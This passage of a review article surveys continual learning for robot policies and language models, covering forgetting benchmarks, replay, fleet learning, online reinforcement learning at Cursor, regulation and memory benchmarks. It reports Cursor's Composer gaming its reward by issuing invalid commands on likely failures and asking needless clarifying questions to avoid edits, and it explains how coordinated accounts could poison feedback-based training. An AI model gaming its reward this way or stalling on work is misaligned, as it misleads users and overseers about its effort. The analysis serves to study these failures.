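| Before the sequence | 56.9 | 55.6 | 83.0 | 51.5 |
| One LoRA trained in sequence | 81.2 (−0.3) | 93.2 (−1.0) | 89.8 (+2.4) | 56.4 |
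| Elastic weight consolidation | 66.1 (−0.7) | 82.6 (−0.1) | 86.6 (−0.8) | 54.8 |
| Replay of demonstrations | 80.2 (−0.6) | 88.8 (−4.5) | 88.8 (+0.2) | 53.0 |
| Dark experience replay | 73.4 (−4.7) | 89.1 (−0.8) | 87.6 (−0.7) | 54.9 |
| Separate LoRA for each task | 79.6 (0) | 92.4 (0) | 88.4 (0) | 51.5 |
| Lower learning rate for the pretrained part | 69.9 (+0.6) | 84.1 (+1.6) | 86.9 (+1.3) | 55.5 |
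| Merging old and new weights | 66.0 (−2.9) | 76.6 (−0.8) | 86.2 (−1.6) | 54.4 |
| Joint training | 85.8 | 95.7 | 90.5 | 54.7 |

Sequential training beat every method except joint training in all three suites. It caused so little forgetting that the protective methods had almost none to prevent, and several of them hindered new learning. Forgetting also stayed below 2 points when the researchers changed the task order, the lighting, the simulator or the model, and it remained low over 30 tasks.

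They then changed one part of the method at a time on the Spatial suite.

| Change | Final average | Backward transfer | Untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | −0.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | −78.7 | 1.1 |
| Small network with 12 million weights | 13.1 | −11.4 | 0.0 |
| All weights trained instead of a LoRA | 7.3 | −40.9 | 0.0 |

Backward transfer makes the small network look better than it was. Its average success fell from 66.8% before the sequence to 13.1% afterwards. It lost most of its ability on the later tasks before it was trained on them and never learned them well, so its success on them had little room to fall.

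The test without LoRA is harder to interpret. Raising the LoRA's rank from 32 to 512 allowed much more complex weight changes, yet forgetting was still only 0.6 points. Full fine-tuning changed the weights about ten times as much in total. The researchers used the same learning rate for both methods, although full fine-tuning usually needs a lower one, which might have caused far less forgetting.

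*Towards Long-Lived Robots* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this with another method, which uses reinforcement learning to train all of a model's weights at a twentieth of that learning rate. The policy proposes several short movements, and the program scores each by how closely it matches a demonstration, so training needs no attempts on the robot. The method also replays five demonstrations of each old task. A real arm learned four tasks, including opening a drawer and hanging up a decorative knot, with backward transfer of −6.1 points, compared with −18.3 for supervised fine-tuning with the same replay. The new method also learned the tasks better, with 80.0% success compared with 56.3%. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce forgetting without LoRA, though this test doesn't show whether it could do so without replay.

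### Why the two simulated studies disagree

The training signal is a better explanation than LoRA for why Pi0 lost 70 points in one study while OpenVLA-OFT lost one point in the other. Pi0's language and movement parts also used LoRA, and only its vision part trained in full. When *Simple Recipe Works* switched to imitation, the loss was 78.7 points, close to what Pi0 and GR00T lost without replay. As with language models, on-policy training may cause less forgetting because it strengthens what the policy already does.

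How well the model can already do the tasks also affects forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* used tasks that the model could already do some of the time, because reinforcement learning that rewards only success can't improve a model that fails every attempt. Refining half-learned skills probably requires smaller changes to the model than learning new ones. The paper's task sequences were also mostly half as long as LIBERO's. It measured forgetting only at the end of each sequence, while LIBERO averages it over all later stages. This difference doesn't explain the paper's low figures, because forgetting that builds up over time would look worse at the end than in an average.

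Reinforcement learning suits a robot that needs to improve at something it can partly do, while imitation with replay is a better fit for teaching a skill it lacks. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of practice, with 10,240 attempts per task in the Spatial and Object tests. At one minute per attempt, one real arm would have to work day and night for about a week to learn a single task, though a fleet of robots could share the work.

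### Ten tasks on real arms

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, make three objections to simulated tests like these.

The tasks in LIBERO are too similar. They all use the same arm and the same kinds of movement, so practicing a new task can help the robot maintain its skill at an old one. For example, putting ketchup in a basket is good practice for putting milk in it.

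A policy that seems to remember a skill may be drawing on pretraining, because developers often include standard benchmarks in pretraining data. This is a fair objection to *Simple Recipe Works*, which deliberately fine-tuned its model on LIBERO first. It is weaker against Liu, Kim and colleagues, who also tested a version of Pi0 with no robot data in its pretraining. With 20% replay, that version lost only 1.6 points on average over three suites.

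The simulated tests use information that a deployed robot wouldn't have. Before training, a program rescales the recorded movements to a standard range. According to Zhu and colleagues, the simulated studies calculated this range from all the tasks, including those the robot hadn't yet reached.

Their own benchmark has five tasks for one arm and five for two arms working together. They used π0.5, the successor to π0, and trained all its weights by imitation. A fifth of the training steps replayed old demonstrations. Each completed step of a task earns partial credit. The table shows the results for the single-arm tasks, in the order the robot learned them.

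| Method | Stack bowls | Hang cup | Press button | Fold towel | Push box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 52 | 85 | 86.9 |
| Sequential, no replay | 20 | 0 | 20 | 32 | 85 | 31.4 |
| Sequential with replay | 100 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 97.2 |
| Joint training | 97.5 | 95 | 33.3 | 92 | 95 | 82.6 |

Backward transfer was −81.0 without replay and +1.5 with it. The two-arm results were similar, with final scores of 38.3 without replay and 97.2 with it. Backward transfer was still about zero when the buffer held just two demonstrations per old task by the last stage, and −9 when it held one. How often training used the buffer mattered more than its size. Replaying in 5% of the steps instead of 20% gave backward transfer of −21, while replaying in 50% made new tasks harder to learn.

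A further test alternated single-arm and two-arm tasks. From single-arm demonstrations, the robot learns to keep the other arm still, which damaged its two-arm skills despite replay. Zhu and colleagues raised the replay share to 30% and sampled two-arm demonstrations twice as often. With these changes, backward transfer over the ten tasks was −2.7.

In *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026), another real robot learned to make a sandwich, then learned other tasks without replay and lost the sandwich skill in stages. Three tasks later, it still picked up the top slice of bread but dropped it beside the plate. After the fourth, it couldn't complete any step. With replay of stored or generated data, it still made the right motions but sometimes let the fried egg slip.

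### How action scaling can ruin an old skill

The rescaling of movements, called action normalisation, affects these results more than its routine nature suggests. For a joint movement a, a common version is

scaled movement = 2 × (a − low) / (high − low) − 1

where low and high are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that movement in the training data. The network learns to produce scaled movements, and the robot's software reverses the formula to get real ones.

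Suppose a robot's joint turns between −2 and +2 degrees per step when it stacks bowls, so an output of 0.5 means a turn of 1 degree. The next task needs turns of −6 to +6 degrees, and the software recalculates the range. The same output now means 3 degrees. When the robot goes back to stacking bowls, the joint turns three times as far as it should and the arm misses the bowl, even if the network's weights haven't changed.

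Keeping the first task's range avoids this but can make later tasks hard to learn. If the first task needs turns of at most half a degree in either direction, a later turn of 5 degrees is scaled to 10, far outside the usual range of about −1 to 1.

In *FAN*, Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of choosing the range on the same robot. All five used replay. The first two columns show final scores on the same five single-arm tasks in two different orders. The other columns show averages over these two sequences and two more sequences with two-arm tasks.

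| Source of the range | Bowls first | Button first | Average of four sequences | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task's own data | 74.2 | 78.5 | 62.0 | −6.3 |
| First task | 97.2 | 45.7 | 77.0 | +0.4 |
| Own data in training, first task in use | 51.3 | 22.0 | 25.9 | −1.4 |
| Recalculated after each new task | 73.7 | 73.0 | 59.0 | −22.7 |
| Eight recordings made in advance | 98.4 | 94.4 | 95.3 | +0.1 |

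The earlier study's score of 97.2 therefore depended on starting with a task that needed a wide range of movement. Starting with the button task cut the score to 45.7. The robot failed to learn later tasks rather than forgetting earlier ones, so backward transfer for that sequence was still close to zero.

The last row shows Hong and colleagues' own method. Before the sequence starts, a person steers the arms through eight recordings, each combining several general movements such as reaching, grasping and turning. The software then keeps the resulting range permanently. This requires no information about future tasks, so it is an easy remedy for the third objection to simulated tests. However, the range has to suit the robot's work. Making it 2.5 times as wide lowered the final score by about 24 points in each of two sequences.

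### Does replay really beat joint training?

Zhu and colleagues gave sequential learning with replay and joint training 24,000 training steps each, and conclude that the sequential method can perform better. They suggest that learning all the tasks at once makes the tasks' gradients conflict.

The single-arm result is weak evidence for this. Joint training scored 14.6 points lower on average, but 13.3 of those points come from one task, pressing the button. On the other four tasks, joint training averaged 94.9 and replay 96.5. Each method had only one training run, so a single unlucky failure could account for nearly all of the gap. The two-arm result is more convincing, because joint training did worse on all five tasks and averaged 83.2 to replay's 97.2. But training both methods for the same number of steps doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since joint training may need longer to reach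 its best result.

Joint training also did best in the other studies that included it. In *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a policy jointly on ten LIBERO tasks until it stopped improving, and it reached 89.6%. Their own method, LifelongVLA, reached 83.2%. Plain replay reached 70.2% and failed completely on one task, while sequential training without replay reached 7.8%. LifelongVLA has a fast LoRA that learns from new data and a slow one that learns only from replay and from the previous version of the model. A small gate sets the mix according to the input. Joint training took 40,000 steps in total, compared with 10,000 per task for the sequential methods.

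### Old skills in changed scenes

Replay may protect a skill only under the conditions in the stored examples. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) repeated the Pi0 experiment with 20% replay and again found almost no forgetting in the standard LIBERO scenes. They then tested the same skills with changes such as a different camera angle, lighting, object layout or wording of the instruction. Under these changes, Pi0 was already less reliable right after learning a task, and it got much worse at that task as it learned others. Backward transfer was −40 points on Spatial, −48 on Object, −42 on Goal and −16 on LIBERO-10. Success often fell to nearly zero after one or two more tasks.

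Some of the relevant information was still in the network. When Ruiz and colleagues fitted a simple formula to Pi0's internal features in the changed scenes, it could often recover the positions of the robot's hand and the object. A formula fitted in the standard scenes usually failed in the changed ones. The researchers suggest that training had narrowed the policy to the standard scenes, so that it could no longer use the information it still encoded in other scenes. They tested one model in a single run.

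*Simple Recipe Works* also varied the camera, lighting and robot position and found little forgetting, but it trained each task under its own fixed conditions and didn't test old skills under new conditions. That test matters more for a household robot, because the kitchen will rarely look exactly as it did when the robot learned to stack the bowls.

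## Learning after release in robot fleets and language-model services

In most continual learning experiments, researchers choose the tasks and supply the data. In service, the work itself produces the data. A robot drops a cup, or a programmer deletes a line that a model suggested, and either event could help train the next version. A system that learns this way repeats five steps:

1. The robots or the language model do their normal work while software records it. Learning requires trying actions with uncertain results, which for a robot can mean broken crockery or an injured person. The recordings may show someone's home or a company's private code.
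2. A person, a program or the users' own behaviour supplies a score. Many jobs give only one result, after thousands of small movements. People often have to judge that result and then put everything back for the next attempt. Anyone who can give feedback can also give false feedback.
3. A central computer trains new weights on the pooled experience. This takes computing time and can damage skills that the new data don't cover.
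4. The developer tests the new weights against the old ones. The more often the weights change, the less time there is for testing.
5. The new weights go to every robot or user, which spreads faults as quickly as improvements.

Coding models have an advantage in the second step. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as easy to check. A developer can let a thousand agents practise on identical copies of a software project, but the owner of a live shopping site would block that many agents from practising on it. A pile of real laundry is harder still to copy, so training robots takes either a lot of time or a lot of robots.

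### Practice with corrections

A robot policy trained only on demonstrations often fails because small errors compound. A slightly bad grip leads to a position that the demonstrations never covered, where a bigger error is more likely. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence used practice to deal with this.

In their method, Recap, the robot attempts a job many times. In some attempts, an expert takes over the controls when the robot makes a mistake. People label each attempt a success or a failure. A second network then learns to predict V, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of time steps still needed. A failed attempt gets a large penalty. The program scores each action by how V changes over the next N steps:

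advantage = −N + V(N steps later) − V(now)

Suppose V is −100 now and −40 after 50 steps. The advantage is −50 − 40 + 100 = +10, so the robot is ten steps further along than expected. If V had risen only to −70, the advantage would be −20, perhaps because the robot fumbled a fold. These values show which part of a long attempt went wrong, even though people judged only the final result.

Recap trains the policy on both good and bad actions, adding "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to its input to label each one. It always labels expert corrections positive, whatever the value function V predicts. When the policy is in use, the software always supplies the positive label.

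Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour in making espresso and folding mixed laundry, and roughly halved the failures. In a stricter T-shirt-folding test, which required the collar to be centred and facing up, two rounds of 600 attempts each brought success to 97% without expert corrections.

Every round of training starts from the pretrained weights, because Amin and colleagues found that this helped avoid drift. A round averaged about 200 GPU-hours. Each task also has its own specialist model, so learning to make coffee can't damage the laundry model. However, no single model learns all the skills.

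### One policy for 16 robots

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on eight tasks with a fleet of 16 two-armed robots made by AGIBOT. Four tasks involved restocking groceries. The others were brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes, and each of these usually took three to five minutes.

The policy started from π0.5 and first trained on 652 hours of stored recordings, including 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways the robots could fail. The fleet then practised for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, and people took over when a robot needed correcting. About half of each training batch came from the new attempts and half from the stored recordings. Only the part of the policy that produces movements kept changing. The robots received new weights every 50 training steps, and in one measured run an update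 typically took 38 seconds to reach them.

| Average score | Demonstrations only | After training on all stored data | After four hours of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four restocking tasks | 84% | 97% | 99% |
| Four longer tasks | 68% | 79% | 91% |
| All eight | 76% | 88% | 95% |

The 95% includes partial credit for unfinished jobs, so it is not the share of jobs that the robots completed. Restocking counted as a success or a failure, but the longer tasks earned credit for each step. A robot making tea that did six of eight steps perfectly, needed a second try at the seventh and failed the eighth would score 81%, even though it did not finish the job. More than half of the improvement came before the live practice began.

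Practice didn't lower the score on any of the eight tasks, which is encouraging for a shared policy. But all eight stayed in the training data throughout, so the setup is closer to joint training than to learning tasks one after another.

### Learning from 96 robots

Expert corrections become harder to provide as a fleet grows. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents Collective Experience Learning, which uses experts to train the first policy and then relies on the robots' own successes.

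When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt. It searches successful attempts from the whole fleet for similar moments and trains the policy more often on the movements the robots made around those moments. It never trains the policy to copy a failed attempt. In a test with 16 robots, removing this search lowered the success rate for packing a phone from 86.7% to 64.2%.

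In the packing task, the robot puts a manual, cable, charger, case and phone into a box and closes the lid. Practice with 96 robots raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers measured this in 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data, so the gain was not specific to the robots that supplied the data.

Across all five tasks in the study, average success was 36.3% after training on demonstrations, 81.0% after expert corrections and 97.3% after the robots' own practice, so the experts contributed most of the improvement. The effect of practice depended on fleet size, and with only eight robots it made the policies for phone packing and stool assembly worse. The researchers kept the practice time per robot fixed, so larger fleets also collected more data. Their results don't show whether 16 robots working six times as long would have done as well as 96.

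Operators still had to label the outcomes and reset the scenes for the 9,834 attempts that the 96 robots made in one working day. Outside the lunch break, an average of only 65 robots were working at any moment. Faults took up 1.3% of robot time, so most of the idle time probably went on resets and other waiting.

The recordings are also large. A typical attempt at packing a phone takes up 1.58 gigabytes, so a day's practice could produce about 15 terabytes, mostly video. Sending that to a data centre is manageable from one site with a dedicated connection, but it would be much harder from private homes, and many owners might not agree to it.

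### Old skills and real customers

None of the main results from these three projects include a test of skills outside the trained tasks.

| | π∗0.6 | Learning While Deploying | Collective Experience Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | One per task | One for eight tasks | One per task |
| Use of older training | Restarts from pretrained weights each round | Half of each batch is stored data on the same tasks | Continues from an expert-trained policy, using recent successes |
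| Test of unrelated skills | None in main results | None in main results | None in main results |
| Setting | Office, home and factory | Company test fleet | One collection site |

Sequential skill tests suggest that this gap matters, since policies trained by imitation without replay lost most of their earlier skills. A household robot, unlike one that only packs phones, needs to remember skills such as folding towels. These results don't show whether it could keep learning this way for months.

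Physical Intelligence came closest to ordinary commercial work. Its announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), describes robots that made espresso from 5:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night, folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home, and assembled 59 boxes that a factory used to pack chocolates. Amin and colleagues give the length of the espresso run as 13 hours. The robots did useful work in real places, but the company doesn't describe a paid service that kept learning from its customers.

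The two fleet studies were further from commercial use. AGIBOT's company summary, *Learning while Deploying* (2026), presents learning across many homes, shops and factories as a future possibility. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety. This limitation is easier to accept when trained staff are watching the robots than when children are playing near them.

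### Why most language models change in versions

Language-model services have no physical scenes to reset, and they have far more users than any robot fleet. But as Transformer explains, developers usually train on human feedback in large rounds before release, not during conversations. Patel complains that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data.

Companies have several reasons to be cautious about letting a released language model learn from its users. Millions of people typically share one set of weights, so a bad lesson from a few users can affect everyone. Business customers build products around a model's behaviour and don't want it to change suddenly. The model could also absorb one user's private text and repeat it to a stranger. Separate weights for every customer would reduce these problems, but the provider would have to store, run and test them all.

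User approval can also be a poor measure of quality. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering.

### Cursor's frequent updates

The coding tool Cursor is a well-documented exception. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept or ignore the suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor uses these choices to train the model.

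In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, then

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model learns to show a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. The training is on-policy, so Cursor has to release each new version to collect data for the next. In September 2025, each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours, and the model was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

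The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work, and the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

Cursor then applied the idea to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each round turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the weights and runs the new version through a set of coding tests. Cursor releases the new version if the tests show no significant decline.

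In a live comparison on Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but they come from real use rather than a simulation. Jackson and colleagues don't give the scores from the tests before release or describe any tests of skills outside coding, so their account is clearer evidence that the model improved at its job than that it kept its earlier skills.

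Training on live feedback also taught Composer two bad habits. One was to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor at first discarded any example that contained one. If success earned +1, failure earned −1 and the model had a 20% chance of success, trying would earn −0.6 on average, while an invalid command would earn nothing. Composer stopped doing this after Cursor began to count invalid commands as failures.

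Composer also started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to exploit its reward in such ways. That is true when users notice a problem and their reactions affect the reward, but users can easily mistake a needless question for carefulness.

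It is also unclear how long the learning lasts. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The weight changes from frequent updates may therefore improve one generation of Composer without carrying over to the next.

### Hostile users

Public chatbots attract some people who want them to misbehave, whereas Cursor users have little reason to accept bad code. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

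Peter Lee, then a vice president at Microsoft, wrote two days later that a group of users had coordinated an attack on a weakness in Tay. Microsoft had tested Tay for many kinds of abuse, but not this one. Tay is an imperfect example of poisoned learning, because some of its worst posts came from users telling it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. But it shows how quickly a public system can meet input that its developers didn't test for.

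Attackers may not need to supply most of the feedback. Suppose ordinary programmers accept an insecure suggestion 20% of the time. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the model learns not to show it. If accounts that always accept it supplied 7% of the feedback, overall acceptance would rise to 25.6%, and the model would learn to show it to everyone. A developer can limit each account's influence and look for sudden changes in feedback, but attackers can respond by using more accounts and changing their feedback more slowly.

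### Testing something that keeps changing

Safety tests run before an update are evidence only about the earlier model, which is similar to the updated one but not identical. Nobody knows in advance whether the update changed behaviour that matters for safety.

If a model answers about 90% of 1,000 independent test questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about one percentage point, so a loss of 0.1 points would be too small to detect. But if the model lost that much with every update and was updated every five hours, it would lose more than three points in a week. Developers therefore need to compare each version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor, and to keep the older one ready in case they need to switch back.

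Rare dangers take even more testing. To show with 95% confidence that a robot makes a dangerous movement in no more than one job in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without one. A robot with exactly that rate would still get through 3,000 jobs safely about 5% of the time. At three minutes each, the trials would take 150 robot-hours for every version, which is impractical if new weights go out after every 50 training steps. A better approach is to put limits on speed and force in separate software that learning can't change, and to test that software thoroughly. These limits wouldn't prevent dangers that don't depend on speed or force, such as a robot putting a hot pan within a child's reach.

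Cursor's tests before release are a compromise between speed and caution. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar process for a coding assistant, where the new model replaces the original only if users accept more of its suggestions. (RLinf is a training framework that Yu and colleagues also used for their robot fleet.) This comparison is a useful test of acceptance, but it would miss faults that users don't notice.

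A model can also do some of the testing itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and to graded answers. The model edited the weights without any gradient steps and submitted an edit only when its own tests supported the change. One edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 held-out problems, and accuracy rose without ever falling over the model's first eight sessions. Updates made this way could take far fewer resources. But a model that chooses both the edit and the tests could miss the same problem in both, so a separate check would still be important.

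### Laws for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, allows some learning after release. Its strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must assess whether such a system meets the rules before selling it, and again after a substantial modification.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documents. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will return as training data. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most uses, and August 2028 for AI in products already covered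 by safety laws.

Robots may also come under the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have "self-evolving" behaviour.

The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. In December 2022, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. The FDA's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the changes, set out the methods for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The guidance covers both automatic updates and those made by people.

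In such a plan, the manufacturer of a program that looks for tumours in scans could propose retraining it every three months on scans from new hospitals and releasing the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set. Regulators can judge that proposal before the retraining happens. A plan for a household robot to learn whatever its owner asks would be much harder to approve, because neither the manufacturer nor the regulator could list the changes or choose all the tests in advance.

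## What continual-learning tests measure and miss

Suppose a language model answers 60 of 100 test questions correctly, then loses 15 of those answers in further training and gains 15 others. Its score is still 60, so backward transfer is zero, even though the model now gets a quarter of the questions it used to answer correctly wrong. The gains don't help a user who needs one of the lost answers, such as a doctor asking about a drug interaction.

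### Losses that an average hides

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* therefore compares models question by question. The researchers took nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair from before and after a stage of training, and counted lost answers and gained answers separately. (The paper calls the gains "backward transfer", which usually means the net change.)

Many of the tests are multiple choice, so some losses are only lucky guesses that didn't repeat. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, the expected share of such losses is

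lucky losses = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

With four options and 60% accuracy before and after training, the model in the example would have guessed about 13 answers correctly before training, and about 5 of those would turn wrong by chance. That leaves about 10 real losses out of 15. The correction assumes that the model guesses afresh after training, so it removes too many losses if the model tends to repeat its old guesses. As a check, the researchers ran each test at least three times and looked only at answers that agreed across two runs. The results were much the same.

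The table shows overall results for one model from each kind of training, as percentages of all questions and corrected for guessing.

| Training | Model | Known before | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
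| Reasoning, little data | s1.1 7B | 62.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, much mixed data | OpenThinker3 7B | 62.1 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning, much data, mathematics only | OpenMath2 8B | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Instruction tuning raised Llama's overall knowledge score only from 54.5% to 55.1%, but the model lost 25.3% of the answers to questions about culture, such as films and sports, and improved greatly in mathematics.

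Earlier studies of sequential training often report severe forgetting, but most of these released models lost less than 15% of answers. The worst losses came from training on mathematics or code alone. Losses may be smaller partly because developers already train on a broad mix of data. Companies also have little reason to release a model that has clearly got worse, so released models may be a favourable sample. The study found no consistent difference in forgetting between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But its models also differed in data, size and starting point, so it is weak evidence against the controlled comparisons in which reinforcement learning caused less forgetting.

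Some answers counted as lost were still there in another form. Coding models sometimes put the right answer inside a program, where the marking software missed it. Base models appeared to forget much less when they were first shown a few worked examples.

### Points lost and shares lost

A model that falls from 90 to 70 keeps most of a skill, while one that falls from 20 to 0 has none left. Both have lost 20 points. Normalised forgetting divides the loss by what there was to lose:

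normalised forgetting = (score before − score after) / (score before − score from guessing)

If guessing scores zero, a fall from 90 to 70 is a loss of 22% of the score above guessing, and a fall from 20 to 0 is a loss of 100%. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25, a fall from 90 to 70 is a loss of 31% of the score above guessing, and a fall from 45 to 25 is a loss of 100%.

This can change which losses look serious. Instruction tuning cost Llama 25.3 points on culture and only 1.6 on mathematics problems that needed a written answer. But the base model had solved just 3.7% of those problems, so it lost 43% of its solutions there, compared with 32% of its answers on culture. (With so few solved problems, some of the 43% is probably random variation between attempts.)

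A method can look better or worse depending on whether forgetting is measured in percentage points or as a share of the starting success rate. On LIBERO's Object suite, the robot policy GR00T lost about as many points with elastic weight consolidation as without it. But it had learned the tasks less well with elastic weight consolidation, so it lost roughly 93% of its starting success rate instead of 78%. Shares can mislead too, because a fall from 2% to 1% counts as a 50% loss. A paper therefore needs to report the starting score as well.

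### Sequences in which experience is useful

These measures show what a system has lost. An agent that keeps notes should also get better at its job, and measuring that improvement requires tasks where earlier experience is useful.

Many benchmarks put existing tasks in a row. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, instead design sequences in which part of an earlier solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working becomes useful again. For example, a coding agent might write a function that reads dates from a file and later need it in a larger program. In coding, research and language reasoning, they compare these sequences with ordinary ones that don't guarantee reuse.

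Researchers tested several ways of storing experience using MemProbe, a method that saves past interactions, general insights and reusable skills, and filters out unreliable ones. Ordinary task sequences did little to separate good memory designs from bad ones, while the designed sequences did so more clearly. Memory may bring no benefit on an ordinary sequence simply because there is nothing to reuse.

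### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six tasks, each with a hidden pattern that a system can discover only by doing the work. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each task.

| Task | Length | What a system can learn | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query an unfamiliar database | 40 questions | Odd names and formats, such as prices in cents | Tables and columns, after question 20 |
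| Map radio channels | 90 scans | Which channels exist, even when silent | More channels appear at each stage |
| Fix bugs | 19 bugs | Where the code and tests are | The software project, after nine bugs |
| Predict survival from an invented disease | 20 reports | Risk factors common to five biased studies | The study, every four reports |
| Play poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed habits | The opponent, four times |
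| Forecast furniture sales | 12 years | Growth rates and the effect of prices | The shop whose sales it sees |

Two of the poker changes bring back an earlier opponent, which tests whether the system still remembers how to beat it.

Every system does each task twice, once with its history and once starting fresh for every question, hand or report. The difference shows how much the experience helped:

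normalised gain = (average with memory − average without) / (maximum − average without)

In the database task, a system may use up to 15 queries to reach each answer, and a correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of those queries used. A system that needs nine queries without memory and three with it scores 0.4 and 0.8. Its score rises by 0.4 out of a possible 0.6, a gain of 67%. The benchmark also reports a reward score, which compares every system with the same memoryless GPT-5.4, so a strong model can earn a high reward without learning anything during the test.

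| Memory | Model | Gain (%) | Reward (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 | $31.5 |
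| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 | $15.2 |

Mem0 stores short memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE updates a playbook of lessons after every question, hand or report. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that summarise a conversation when it gets too long.

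Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for ACE, which gained less than half as much as full history with the same model and cost more than three times as much, but not for Mem0, which matched full history. The official results page, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, has slightly different figures that put Mem0 ahead, with a gain of 22.4% compared with 18.9% for full history. The margins of error are wide, and they leave out random variation in the memoryless scores because the researchers ran each memoryless version only once.

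The notepad raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 18.2% but GPT-5.4's by only 7.8%. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models across three agent programs and several memory systems, and also found that models differ widely in how they use the same memory. A memory system that works well with one model may therefore do little for another.

Asawa and colleagues also measured retention separately from adaptation. A gain on the first item after a change, such as the first hand against a new opponent, must come from learning in earlier stages. Later gains can come from practice within the new stage. Sonnet with a notepad retained the most between stages but adapted less well. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its full history, retained almost nothing, so their gains came mostly from repetition within a stage.

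### Results for newer models

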